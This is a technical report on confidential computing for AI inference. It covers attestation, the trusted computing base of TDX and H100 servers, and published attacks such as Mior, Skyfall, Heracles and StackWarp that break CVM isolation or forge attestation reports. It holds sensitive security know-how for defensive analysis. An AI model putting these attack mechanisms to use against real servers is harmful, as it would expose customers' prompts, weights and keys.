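# Confidential Computing for AI Workloads and Why Its Trusted Computing Base Is Hard to Verify

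## What confidential computing protects, and from whom

Confidential computing lets people run a program on someone else's computer while the hardware keeps the computer's owner from reading the program's data or altering its work. Intel and AMD build it into their server processors, and NVIDIA builds it into its recent data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI). Vendors have long offered it for medical records, payment data and cryptographic keys. AI companies now use it to protect both the model and the text users send to it. Another possible use is still mostly a proposal. A chip that can report which program it has loaded might let an AI developer prove claims about its systems to a regulator or rival state that has no reason to trust the developer.

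All of these uses rely on hardware, firmware and keys that few people outside the manufacturers can inspect. How far users can trust them depends on how well anyone can check those parts, and checking them is harder than it sounds.

### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Data can be at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, or in use in memory while a program works on it. Encryption protects data well in the first two states. A company can encrypt its files before storing them, and a web browser encrypts what it sends. Data in use is harder to protect because a program normally has to decrypt data into memory before it can calculate with it, and whoever controls the memory can then read the data.

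A cloud provider usually divides a server among customers by running virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, each with its own operating system. The hypervisor is the program that creates these machines and allots them memory and processor time. On an ordinary server, it can read everything they hold in memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers, lists the layers that a cloud customer must normally trust: the hardware, the firmware (built-in software that starts a device and runs its circuits), the host operating system, the hypervisor, and the orchestration system that the provider uses to assign work to servers. An attacker who breaks into one of these layers, or an employee with the right password, may be able to read the customer's data.

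For a language model, the exposed data includes nearly everything of value. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the prompt, the generated text, the model's working memory of the conversation, and its weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. All of these are unencrypted in the server's memory and on the connections between its chips while the model runs. Microsoft's Azure cloud already encrypts data at rest and in transit, and Microsoft offers confidential computing as a way to keep data in use hidden from Microsoft itself, as the cloud operator.

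### The definition and the words in it

The Consortium's longer paper, *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), defines the technique as protecting data in use "by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a region of a computer whose code and data the hardware protects from the rest of the machine and from its operator. A TEE that consists of a whole virtual machine is called a confidential virtual machine, or CVM. The host is everything outside the TEE on the same server, which means the firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor, along with the people who run them.

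Attestation relies on three ordinary cryptographic tools, which are hashes, digital signatures and certificates. A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file or program of any length. Changing one letter of the input produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two inputs share one, so a hash works as a fingerprint. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and that the message has not changed since. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given chip or company. Certificates can form a chain, in which the chip maker's main key is used to certify an intermediate key, and the intermediate key is used to certify the key inside one particular chip. Someone who already has the maker's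 main public key can then check a chip they have never seen.

In attestation, a checker sends a machine a random number. Trusted hardware in the machine collects hashes of the loaded firmware and software, called measurements, and signs them together with the random number. The checker follows the certificate chain, compares the measurements with those that acceptable software would produce, and confirms that the random number is present, which shows that the report isn't an old one being resent. The checker sends secrets, such as a prompt or the key that decrypts a model's weights, only after these checks pass.

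### Who distrusts whom

Confidential computing for AI involves the user, the model's owner, the developer of the software that runs it, the operator of the machine, the chip maker, and sometimes an outside checker. One company may have several of these roles. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) covers inference, which means running a trained model, and starts from a conflict between three of these parties. The user wants to keep prompts and answers private without trusting the model owner or the operator. The model owner wants to keep the weights private without trusting the user or the operator. The operator wants to host the service and be able to assure the other two that it cannot see the prompts, answers or weights.

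Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical problem may want neither the cloud provider nor the AI company to read the conversation. A TEE can keep the host from reading it, but the software inside the TEE still handles the conversation in readable form and could save a copy or send one elsewhere. The user's privacy therefore depends heavily on the software developer, whom the hardware does not restrain. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want users to be able to confirm which software is running and audit where it sends their data, because otherwise users would have to trust the model owner.

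An AI company that puts its weights on rented machines knows its own software but distrusts the operator, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. The operator may be the customer, if the company installs the model on the customer's premises. This market is growing. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Welcome to the October 2026 Newsletter* (2026) reported on NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal, a product meant to let developers of frontier models run them on other companies' infrastructure and keep control of the weights. The attackers may also be much more capable than a curious system administrator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report on securing model weights that recommends confidential computing for models that the most capable states would want to steal, provided the TEE includes protection against physical attack. They add that a company might want to keep the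 weights of dangerous models out of its own staff's reach, from the start of training onward.

Claims made to a regulator raise a different problem, which is how to establish that a statement is true. A developer may say, for instance, that the model now serving the public is the one that passed a safety evaluation, which is hard to confirm from outside. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what a provider could secretly use in place of the advertised model: a smaller model, a version with lower numerical precision, a shorter context, a cheaper hidden prompt, or a stored answer to a similar question. At low rates of substitution, the regulator cannot detect the change from the text alone. The developer could hand over the weights so that the regulator could rerun the computation, but the weights are the secret it most wants to keep. The regulator (the verifier) therefore doubts the developer's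 word, while the developer (the prover) doubts that the regulator would keep the weights secret.

Early versions of this arrangement exist. In August 2026 the Consortium reported that Google DeepMind was working with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and others to test a Gemini Flash Lite model against confidential benchmarks. The method, which it called double-blind, is meant to keep the testers' questions secret from the company and the company's model secret from the testers. Both sides of this pilot are willing partners. A regulator facing a reluctant company has a harder job, because the prover often operates the machine too, so the party with a motive to cheat has unlimited physical access to the server.

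In all of these arrangements, the user, the model owner and the regulator rely on the chip maker to have built the isolation properly and to have protected the keys that sign the attestation reports.

### From enclaves to GPUs

Intel brought the idea to ordinary processors in 2015 with Software Guard Extensions, or SGX, which protects a small region, called an enclave, inside a single application. Developers often had to split their programs into trusted and untrusted parts, which was laborious but kept the protected code short enough to review. AMD's SEV-SNP (2021) and Intel's TDX (2023) instead protect a whole virtual machine, so existing software can run with little or no change, but the protected region then includes an entire operating system. Protected virtual machines have largely replaced enclaves. Intel has announced that its coming Diamond Rapids server platform will be the last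 to support SGX, with security updates into the early 2030s, according to the Consortium's October 2026 newsletter. AI workloads also needed protection on the GPU. NVIDIA's first scheme, on its Ampere chips, hid data but could not protect code or stop tampering. NVIDIA then added a full confidential mode to the H100, of the Hopper generation, and opened it for early use in July 2023. In the next generation, Blackwell, the mode also encrypts traffic between GPUs, which matters because large models run across several of them. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* lists the newer Vera Rubin platform alongside Hopper and Blackwell.

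### What the hardware promises and what it leaves out

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (nobody unauthorised can read something), integrity (nobody unauthorised can change it) and availability (it works when needed). The Consortium's technical paper requires a TEE to give some assurance of data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. Integrity matters even to somebody with no secrets. If the host cannot alter the program or its data, the output is what the program actually computed, and that may be all a regulator cares about.

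The list does not include availability, and the Consortium says that current hardware does not address attacks on it. The hypervisor still controls when a virtual machine gets processor time, and the operator can still shut the machine down. A cloud provider can therefore switch off a rented model even if it cannot read it. In the regulator's case, a developer that dislikes what an attestation report would show can let the machine stop responding, and the regulator cannot tell from the hardware whether the cause is evasion or an equipment fault.

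A threat model states what an attacker is assumed to be able to do and which attacks a design does not address. The Consortium's covers malicious software anywhere on the host, attacks on the attestation protocol, and simple physical attacks such as plugging a hostile device into a port. It excludes invasive attacks on the chip itself, and vendors set their own limits on which physical attacks they cover. The Consortium has the modest goal of reducing the operator's access until such an attack is no longer "economically or logically viable", and it concedes that nation states and some academic laboratories may weigh the costs differently. This standard is sensible for a company worried about a dishonest administrator, but less reassuring for a state guarding against another state, because nation states are among the attackers it may not deter.

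### Confidential computing and its cryptographic rivals

Two families of cryptography aim at parts of the same problem without a protected chip.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data. The user encrypts a prompt, the server runs the model on it without decrypting it, and only the user can decrypt the answer. Even an operator who owns the machine and can probe it freely learns nothing about the prompt, as long as a certain mathematical problem stays hard and the user's key stays safe. However, the method does not show that the server did the right calculation. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, assume that the server follows the protocol but tries to learn the user's data. Their server also holds the model's weights unencrypted, so their scheme would protect a user's private chat but not the weights of an owner renting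 out a model. Homomorphic encryption is also slow. On one H100, they needed 366 seconds to process an input of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a model of 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, generated each output token with the same model in just under 100 seconds on a GPU.

Zero-knowledge proofs address the regulator's question. The developer publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights. It then attaches a mathematical proof to an answer, showing that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing about the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, see the advantage as a guarantee that rests on cryptographic assumptions rather than trust in a chip vendor. The proof does not hide the user's prompt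 from the provider, who has to read it to run the model.

Most of the extra computation falls on the prover. Xia and colleagues cite nearly 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed one input, and about a thousandfold slowdown for a fine-tuning step. FlashProve, which Song calls the most efficient full proof system known, takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as a well-run server takes to read the prompt. *Maverick* (2026) reports that its system, running on the much larger Llama 4, takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single token after a 1,024-token prompt, and about 21 more seconds to verify it. These figures are changing. Xia and colleagues also list a system called Attestable, whose vendor reports a much higher speed of 53 tokens a second, with proofs, for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. Song also objects that most full proofs cover a version of the model rewritten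 in whole numbers or fixed-point arithmetic, while the provider serves customers from a floating-point version, and the two versions' outputs can diverge over a long answer.

The slowdown from confidential computing is far smaller than seventyfold. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 per cent loss in throughput on H100s. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on the same Blackwell server with the protection on and off. They found a loss of 1 to 3 per cent for well-configured inference and 10 to 13 per cent for training on eight GPUs. Careless configuration can raise the loss for inference to 30 or 40 per cent. Their tests measured only speed and assumed that the security works. According to Song, confidential computing shifts trust to the chip vendor's root keys, its firmware, and the hardware's resistance to side channels,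 which leak information through signals such as timing and power use.

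## The trusted computing base: everything that has to be right

The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of parts whose failure would break a system's security guarantee. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute, lists hardware, firmware and software as "the combination responsible for enforcing a security policy". For confidential computing, the TCB must also include cryptographic keys, because someone who steals the right key can defeat the protection even when every chip and program works as designed.

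A part belongs in the TCB if an attacker who controls it could break the guarantee. For confidentiality, an encrypted disk is outside the TCB because the attacker would get only scrambled data. Chrapek and Copik point out that Intel's TDX leaves disk encryption to the user, so a customer who forgets to encrypt the disk puts the host's storage back in the TCB.

What belongs in the TCB also depends on the guarantee. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* points out that a trusted system must be trusted for something. The hypervisor is outside the TCB for the secrecy of a prompt but inside it for availability, because the service cannot stay up without it. The parties may also see the same part differently. A company that wrote its own inference engine (the program that feeds prompts to the model and collects the answers) may hardly think of it as a risk, even though it is one of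 the biggest risks for the company's users.

### Trusted, trustworthy and exposed

Here, calling a component "trusted" means only that the guarantee depends on it. It doesn't mean the component is "trustworthy", which would require good grounds for depending on it. Designers therefore try to keep the list of trusted components short.

Every TDX customer relies on Intel's microcode, the low-level code that turns a processor's instructions into hardware operations. Google engineers spent nine months reviewing the first version of TDX with Intel's cooperation, and Intel gave them the source code of the main software components but not of the microcode. Aktas, Cohen and colleagues (2023) concede in *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* that some aspects of the review "are based on trust".

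The attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can reach the TCB and try to make it fail. A large TCB may have fewer such points than a small one. NVIDIA's driver, which the operating system uses to control the GPU, has about 1.25 million lines of code behind a narrow set of system calls, according to *StepStone*, by Zou, Pu and colleagues. *StepStone* reports 11 previously unreported bugs, found by sending the driver automatically generated inputs through CUDA, NVIDIA's library for programming GPUs, which has more than 400 functions. Those bugs matter most where strangers can run their own programs on the GPU. In a CVM that runs only one company's inference engine, the host is the more pressing threat, and it reaches the driver instead through the shared memory where the driver and the GPU exchange messages.

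New features tend to enlarge both the TCB and the attack surface. Version 1.5 of TDX added live migration, which moves a running CVM from one server to another so that the cloud provider can repair or update the first. This required new host commands and a lot of code to handle them. The feature is mostly for the provider's convenience, but its code is in the customer's TCB even if their CVM is never migrated.

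### One server, ten parts

For a server with an Intel processor running TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, Intel's own list of trusted parts on the processor side is short. Aktas and colleagues report that it contains the processor hardware, the TDX module (which manages CVMs and keeps the host out of them), a family of signed start-up programs called authenticated code modules, and a small SGX enclave that signs attestation reports. On an AMD server, firmware on a separate security co-processor does much of the TDX module's work.

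NVIDIA has not published a comparable list with enough detail to work from. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) worked out what the H100's trusted parts are by intercepting traffic between the driver and the hardware and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents. The GPU boots in stages through a chain of small internal processors, and each stage checks the next one's firmware. On some boards, the chain begins outside the GPU, in a Microchip controller.

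| Part | Who makes or runs it | Is the source public? | What falls if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU silicon and microcode | Intel | No | Everything in the CVM, and the processor's attestation |
| TDX module and its loaders | Intel | Yes | The barrier between the host and the CVM's memory |
| Guest kernel and system services | Linux developers and the distributor | Yes | Everything in the CVM |
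| NVIDIA kernel driver | NVIDIA | Yes, in the open version | The keys that protect traffic to the GPU, and the CVM's kernel |
| CUDA libraries | NVIDIA | No | Any data the AI program passes through them |
| Inference engine | The model owner or an open-source project | Varies | Prompts, answers and weights |
| GPU boot code and firmware engines | NVIDIA | Mostly no | Data in GPU memory, and the GPU's attestation |
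| External root-of-trust chip, where fitted | Microchip | No | One of two checks on the GPU's first firmware |
| Certificate authorities | Intel and NVIDIA | Not applicable: the signing keys are secret | The ability to tell a real report from a forged one |
| Revocation and reference-value services | NVIDIA, for the GPU | No | The checker's ability to reject a leaked key or outdated firmware |

The guest kernel is the core of the operating system inside the CVM, and it can read the memory of every program there. A root of trust is the first component in a chain of checks, so no earlier component can verify it. Revocation means withdrawing a certificate before it expires, usually because someone has stolen the key. Reference values are the measurements a checker expects. For the GPU, the checker downloads them from NVIDIA, in files NVIDIA has signed. NVIDIA also makes the chip, signs its firmware,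 certifies its key, defines which firmware is acceptable and reports whether the certificate has been revoked, so the process includes no check that is independent of NVIDIA.

A "yes" in the third column can mean different things. Intel's public *tdx-module* repository includes build instructions that let anyone produce a file identical to the official TDX module, so outsiders can check that the published source matches the program that runs. NVIDIA publishes the source of its open kernel modules with every driver release but also ships a proprietary version.

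### How much code that is

Engineers often use lines of code as a rough measure of a TCB, because more code leaves more room for mistakes. Several published figures cover parts of the server, but none covers all of it.

The TDX module is probably the smallest of the large pieces. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) report in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* that version 1.5 of the module added 34,862 lines to version 1.0, including 8,034 lines of tables and definitions. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) puts seL4, an operating-system core known for its small size, at tens of thousands of lines and the hypervisor Xen at about 200,000. The additions to the TDX module alone are in the same range as a complete minimal kernel. NVIDIA's driver is about six times the size of Xen.

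The guest kernel's size is harder to estimate. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the technology writer sk ran four counting tools on a June 2026 version of Linux and found about 43.2 million lines across all files, of which about 32.4 million were code. Most of that code supports hardware the CVM doesn't have. AMD's graphics driver alone is 6.35 million lines, and a server with NVIDIA GPUs doesn't need it. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* puts an enclave that contains a whole Linux kernel on the order of millions of lines, which is a better guide to how much code a CVM relies on.

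All such counts need to be interpreted with care. Zou and colleagues put AMD's driver at about 250,000 lines, a twenty-fifth of sk's figure. Part of the difference may come from machine-generated hardware definitions, which one count could include and another leave out. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* reports a TCB of 40,000 to 60,000 lines for its own system, but it leaves out the microcode and some other firmware because their code isn't public, and treats them as hardware. Counting this way lets a designer reduce a TCB's reported size by moving functions into components whose code nobody can count. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, calls it unreasonable to compare the security of two designs by TCB size alone. The figures do show that a CVM's owner relies on far more code than any team could read closely, and that most of it comes from the guest's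 own software rather than from the hardware vendors' isolation layer.

### Why the GPU depends on the CVM

NVIDIA's confidential mode can protect a workload only when it runs alongside a CVM, which Gu and colleagues count as a critical part of the GPU's TCB.

Weights and prompts reach the CVM first and are readable there until the driver encrypts them and sends them to the GPU. The CVM also has all the privileges needed to configure the GPU. The driver inside the CVM starts the GPU's main firmware and agrees on a master secret with the GPU. They derive every key for the traffic between them from that secret. The program that checks the GPU's attestation report also runs inside the CVM, and once the check has passed, the GPU's user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

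An attacker who takes over the CVM therefore does not need to break the GPU. The GPU would still reject firmware that lacks NVIDIA's signature, but the attacker can copy data before it is encrypted and use the driver's keys to decrypt what the GPU sends back. Any flaw that exposes a CVM to the host, on Intel or AMD processors, also exposes the GPU attached to it. The survey found that most GPU TEE designs, not only NVIDIA's, rely on a CPU TEE to protect the driver.

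The CVM's security depends less on the GPU than the GPU's does on the CVM. An H100 cannot read the CVM's private memory and exchanges data with it through a shared buffer, so a compromised GPU exposes only what the program sent to it. For a language model, that includes the weights and the conversation.

A checker therefore needs evidence about both the CVM and the GPU, because even a perfect GPU report gives little assurance if the machine's CVM is compromised. On the newer Blackwell server that Asad and Grunseid tested, the checker receives a signed report on the CVM from TDX and another from the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of evidence has passed the checks.

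### What leaves the list and what joins it

TDX removes the provider's hypervisor, host operating system and start-up firmware from the TCB for confidentiality and integrity, along with the administrators who control them. This is a large gain for a customer who mainly worries about dishonest or careless employees of the cloud provider.

The customer still has to trust Intel's silicon. The additions to the trusted computing base are mostly the components that enforce the isolation and prove it to outsiders. Aktas and colleagues describe the TDX module as essentially a peer hypervisor that sits between the CVM and the host's hypervisor, and they note that it is hard to write a hypervisor without bugs. The customer therefore trusts a more specialised hypervisor from Intel instead of the provider's.

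Dependence on the vendors' keys is newer, since renting an ordinary virtual machine doesn't require Intel to certify anything. With TDX, according to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), the root of trust lies in Intel's manufacturing infrastructure, and *SoK* (2025) traces the certificates behind an attestation report to an Intel certificate authority. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who obtains a chip's key, or can get a key of their own certified, can in principle produce valid reports for any measurements they like without having the chip. A corrupt certificate authority therefore endangers everyone who accepts that vendor's certificates, while a corrupt administrator endangers the servers of one provider.

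The operator can also re-enter the TCB if it verifies the attestation reports. Swidowski and colleagues note that customers may use an outside service, such as Intel's or Google Cloud's, to verify these reports, though customers still decide whether to trust the result. A customer who rents a CVM from Google and lets Google verify it must therefore trust the operator again.

### How small chances add up

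When every part must hold, a long list is a weakness even if each part is good. The following numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that each of the ten parts in the table has a 2 per cent chance, over some fixed period, of containing a flaw that an attacker finds and uses. Each part then holds with probability 0.98. If the parts fail independently, the chance that all ten hold is

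0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82,

and the chance that the guarantee breaks is 1 − 0.82, or about 18 per cent. To bring that down to 1 per cent, each part would need a failure chance of about 0.1 per cent.

The parts' failures probably cluster rather than occur independently, because several parts come from the same company, which may use the same engineers, tools and signing keys for them. If each of ten parts has a 2 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can be anywhere from 2 per cent, if they always fail together, to 20 per cent, if no two ever do. Clustering lowers that chance, but it also makes redundant checks less useful. On boards with the Microchip controller, both that chip and the GPU's own boot code check the GPU's first firmware. If each check failed independently 2 per cent of the time, both would fail together once in 2,500 cases. But if both accepted signatures from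 the same key, an attacker who stole that key could defeat both checks.

Ten is too low a count, because some parts outside the table can compromise parts inside it. Intel's authenticated code modules all run at the same level of privilege, and Aktas and colleagues warn that a flaw in any one of them, even one unrelated to TDX, could compromise the others. The most serious programming error they found was in the module that sets up TDX. The module mishandled interruptions as it finished, which would have let untrusted code run with its privileges. Intel fixed the error before the product shipped.

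The 2 per cent figure also depends on the attacker. A state with the patience to examine all ten parts raises the figure for each, and at 10 per cent each the combined probability is 65 per cent. For the TDX module, 2 per cent looks too low. In 2025 Swidowski and colleagues found a flaw in the version then in production that let the hypervisor fully compromise a CVM, and four more that leaked the module's own confidential memory. Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers.

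## How the CPU isolates a virtual machine from its host

The flaws that Google's engineers found in the TDX module in 2025 were serious because the module exists to keep the hypervisor out of a CVM's memory. In both TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts each CVM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and a separate mechanism controls which machine can use which piece of memory.

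Encryption alone is not enough, because a host that cannot read a page of memory (a block usually of 4 kilobytes) could still overwrite it or put another in its place. Pages can be swapped because every address in a virtual machine is translated twice. The guest kernel translates a program's addresses into what it treats as physical addresses, and a second set of page tables translates those into real locations in the server's memory. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor writes this second set and could change an entry so that when a guest reads the page with its list of passwords, it gets a different page.

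### AMD's table of page owners

SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor manage the second set of page tables but checks the resulting address translations against a separate list, AMD's Reverse Map Table (RMP). The RMP has one entry for every page of physical memory, recording which virtual machine owns the page, at what guest address, and whether the hypervisor may write to it. Matsushita and Kourai (2026) contrast SEV-SNP's approach with designs in which trusted software guarantees the translation.

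In a sample table from a talk at Black Hat (2025), a security conference, physical page 0x0000 belongs to machine 5 at address 0x4000, and page 0x3000 belongs to machine 7 at address 0xFA000. If the hypervisor edits its page tables so that machine 5's address 0x4000 leads to page 0x3000, the processor checks the entry for that page, finds that the owner and address don't match, and blocks the access. The hypervisor can still assign a page to a machine or take one back, but doing so clears a flag in the page's entry, and the guest has to accept the page before using it again.

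The Reverse Map Table (RMP) stops the hypervisor from writing to the pages of a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The hypervisor can still read those pages, but it gets only ciphertext because they are encrypted with the CVM's own key. An optional feature called ciphertext hiding stops it from reading the ciphertext as well.

The RMP is most vulnerable at start-up, because it sits in ordinary memory protected by its own entries, and those entries are empty when the server powers on. Schlüter and Shinde (2025) call this a Catch-22. AMD's Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small separate processor on the same chip, fills in the table while the hardware is supposed to block all other writes to it. The PSP is also AMD's root of trust. It manages each CVM's sensitive records and signs the attestation reports, so an attacker who manipulates it can undermine both the isolation and the evidence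 for it. The PSP's firmware has also had bugs, and *All Your Secrets Belong to Us* (Dohrmann, 2024) presented exploits for two of them.

### Intel's secure page tables

Intel allows only the TDX module, not the hypervisor, to edit the page tables for a CVM's private memory. According to *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), these tables are stored in memory encrypted under the CVM's own key. The paper also describes an attack that requires a circuit board in the memory socket.

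According to Swidowski and colleagues, the hypervisor still starts the process by requesting a new machine from the module and supplying a key number and a page for the machine's control records. The module then programs a private key for that number into the memory-encryption hardware, so the hypervisor has the number but not the key. Next, the hypervisor supplies memory pages one at a time. The module enters each page in the secure page tables, copies in its starting contents and adds them to the measurement. Once the module has finalised the measurement, the machine can run. The hypervisor can still request changes, and the module checks whether each one is allowed at that stage of the machine's life.

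The two designs tend to fail in different places. AMD's processor does the routine checking in hardware, but the check is reliable only if the PSP filled in the table correctly. Intel relies on a large program, the TDX module, which must handle requests from a hostile hypervisor correctly for as long as the server runs. Many recent attacks on AMD involve the PSP and the table, while most of the flaws reviewers found in TDX were in the module's code.

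### What the hypervisor still does

A cloud provider needs to keep managing its servers, so the hypervisor retains much control. It allocates memory and processor time, moves memory pages, configures the processor cores and delivers interrupts, which are signals that make a processor pause its current task to handle another. The host's start-up firmware, the BIOS, also configures how the parts of the chip communicate. Each of these jobs gives an attacker a way to influence a CVM without accessing its memory directly.

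In *HECKLER*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) sent false interrupts to CVMs on both AMD and Intel processors, which let them bypass authentication and gain full administrator access. According to SecurityWeek, AMD replied that the vulnerability was in the Linux kernel's support for SEV-SNP. That may be fair, but the customer is still exposed because the guest kernel is in the customer's TCB.

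Moving pages is risky because the processor has to re-encrypt a page for its new location. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) found that a host can test guesses about a page's contents by carefully choosing where the page moves. They recovered encryption keys and user passwords from SEV-SNP machines.

The StackWarp attack uses the host's control over the processor's configuration to interfere with the circuit that tracks a program's stack, the area of memory where the program records what to do next. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues showed in *StackWarp* that a host can shift a CVM's position in its stack without touching the encrypted memory. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an attacker could recover a private key from a single faulty signature, get past password prompts and run code in the guest's kernel. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025.

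### Mior

*Mior* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, is the most thorough recent break of SEV-SNP. It began with AMD's Infinity Fabric, the network that carries data between the processor cores, the PSP, the memory and attached devices. The attack changed the network's routing so that some of the PSP's writes went to a device the attacker controlled instead of to main memory.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the device was a graphics card. The team chose one because they believe the PSP reads values back to check them, and the card could return what the PSP had written. Start-up therefore finished without errors, although part of the real RMP was still uninitialised, including the entry that protects the RMP itself. The hypervisor could then rewrite the RMP's protections. The team used this to turn on debugging in a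 CVM whose owner had disabled it, which let them read and change its memory. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts.

In a second test, the team copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one. The PSP then signed attestation reports describing the harmless software. A checker could therefore send a cloud customer's secrets to the wrong machine. For a regulator, the forged report is the more serious result, because a developer could use it to claim to be running one program while running another. Ciphertext hiding did not stop the attack in either test, because the attack used the PSP's own authority over the machine.

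Mior requires an attacker to control the hypervisor and the BIOS and to have a device on the server's PCIe bus, the standard connection for expansion cards. For the tests, the team changed the BIOS to leave the memory-routing settings unlocked. They ran the attack only on AMD's EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor, and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. A cloud employee with limited access might not meet these conditions, but a company that owns its server can. AI servers normally contain graphics cards, which meet the PCIe requirement. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP treats the BIOS as untrusted, so AMD cannot dismiss the attack on the grounds that it requires control of the BIOS.

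AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August 2026. As of November, it planned to give server makers the corresponding platform firmware in December. Customers get the BIOS update from those makers.

### Four earlier attacks on the same protections

Mior followed several attacks on the RMP and on the PSP's connection to memory. *RMPocalypse* (2025) affected every AMD processor generation that supports SEV-SNP, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack depends on a single write to the RMP. Tom's Hardware reported that Fabricked succeeded every time without physical access or any code inside the victim's machine. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) also succeeded every time, by making the PSP use out-of-date values from memory while the processor cores held newer ones.

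| Attack | Dates | What goes wrong | What the attacker controls | AMD processors | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Public October 2025 | Processor cores can write to the RMP while the PSP is filling it in | Host software | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | AMD released fixes in October 2025 |
| Fabricked | Reported August 2025, public April 2026 | The PSP's writes to the RMP never reach memory | Hypervisor and BIOS settings | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | AMD released patches |
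| BreakFAST | Reported September 2025, published 2026 | The PSP's reads and writes go to the chip's control network | Host software | Zen 4 and 5 | AMD acknowledged two vulnerabilities |
| Staleus | Reported September 2025, published August 2026 | The PSP and the cores see different versions of memory | Hypervisor only | Zen 4 and 5 | AMD issued an advisory |

Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior all interfere with the Infinity Fabric, but each has a different cause. Mior describes its flaw as unrelated to Fabricked and to the fix for it. This pattern suggests that AMD has been closing individual routes to the PSP while others stay open. Staleus does not apply to Intel TDX, which does not use a co-processor like the PSP as its root of trust.

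### Skyfall

Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google made Skyfall public in November 2026. The attack recovers decrypted data from inside the chip, so a correctly filled table and a secret encryption key would not have stopped it.

The leak comes from the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. AMD's processors save time by using a short hash of an item's address to guess where it sits in the cache. Two addresses can share a hash, so the processor may briefly pick up the wrong item. It corrects the mistake before the program gets a result, but the timing of instructions can reveal what the item was. AMD first disclosed flaws of this kind, known as Transient Scheduler Attacks, in July 2025. *SKYFALL* found that the processor also makes these hashes for physical addresses and for its own internal memory, which lets an attacker reach more kinds of data. When a CVM fails to start, part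 of its saved state stays in the cache instead of being cleared as usual, and the hypervisor can recover it.

The team extracted the contents of a CVM's registers (the processor's small working stores) and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they altered the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead use a known technique for running a CVM step by step. *SKYFALL* also recovered decrypted copies of AMD's microcode updates. Unlike Mior, the attack only reads data, so it could expose prompts, weights and keys but does not by itself let the host change a computation.

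AMD lists a microcode fix for Skyfall dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send platform firmware to server makers in November.

### Three reviews of Intel TDX

Much of the evidence about TDX comes from joint reviews with Intel rather than independent attacks. Each of the three reviews found serious flaws.

Aktas and colleagues' 2023 review of Intel TDX found 81 potential attack vectors and ten confirmed vulnerabilities, according to SoS-VO's *Google Audit Finds Vulnerabilities in Intel TDX*. Intel fixed nine in the code and addressed the tenth by changing its guidance to developers. The worst vulnerability was that the start-up module mishandled interruptions.

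Microsoft researchers then spent four months reviewing version 1.5 with Intel. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) examined 29 attack vectors and reported six vulnerabilities, all of which Intel has fixed. It also made 15 recommendations for further hardening. Three of the vulnerabilities broke the central security guarantee of TDX by letting an attacker forge attestation data or take over the whole module. One forgery exploited a circular dependence in live migration. A helper machine protects the attestation data while a CVM moves between servers, but a checker can trust that helper only if the attestation data is already sound. A hostile host could therefore supply its own helper and change the data during the move.

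That forgery scored 6.0 out of 10, or "medium", on the industry's usual severity scale, and SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives the same score for the AMD flaw. The scale lowers the score when an attacker needs high privileges. This makes sense on an ordinary server, but confidential computing assumes that the attacker already has those privileges. A customer who patched in order of score could leave some of the most important fixes until last.

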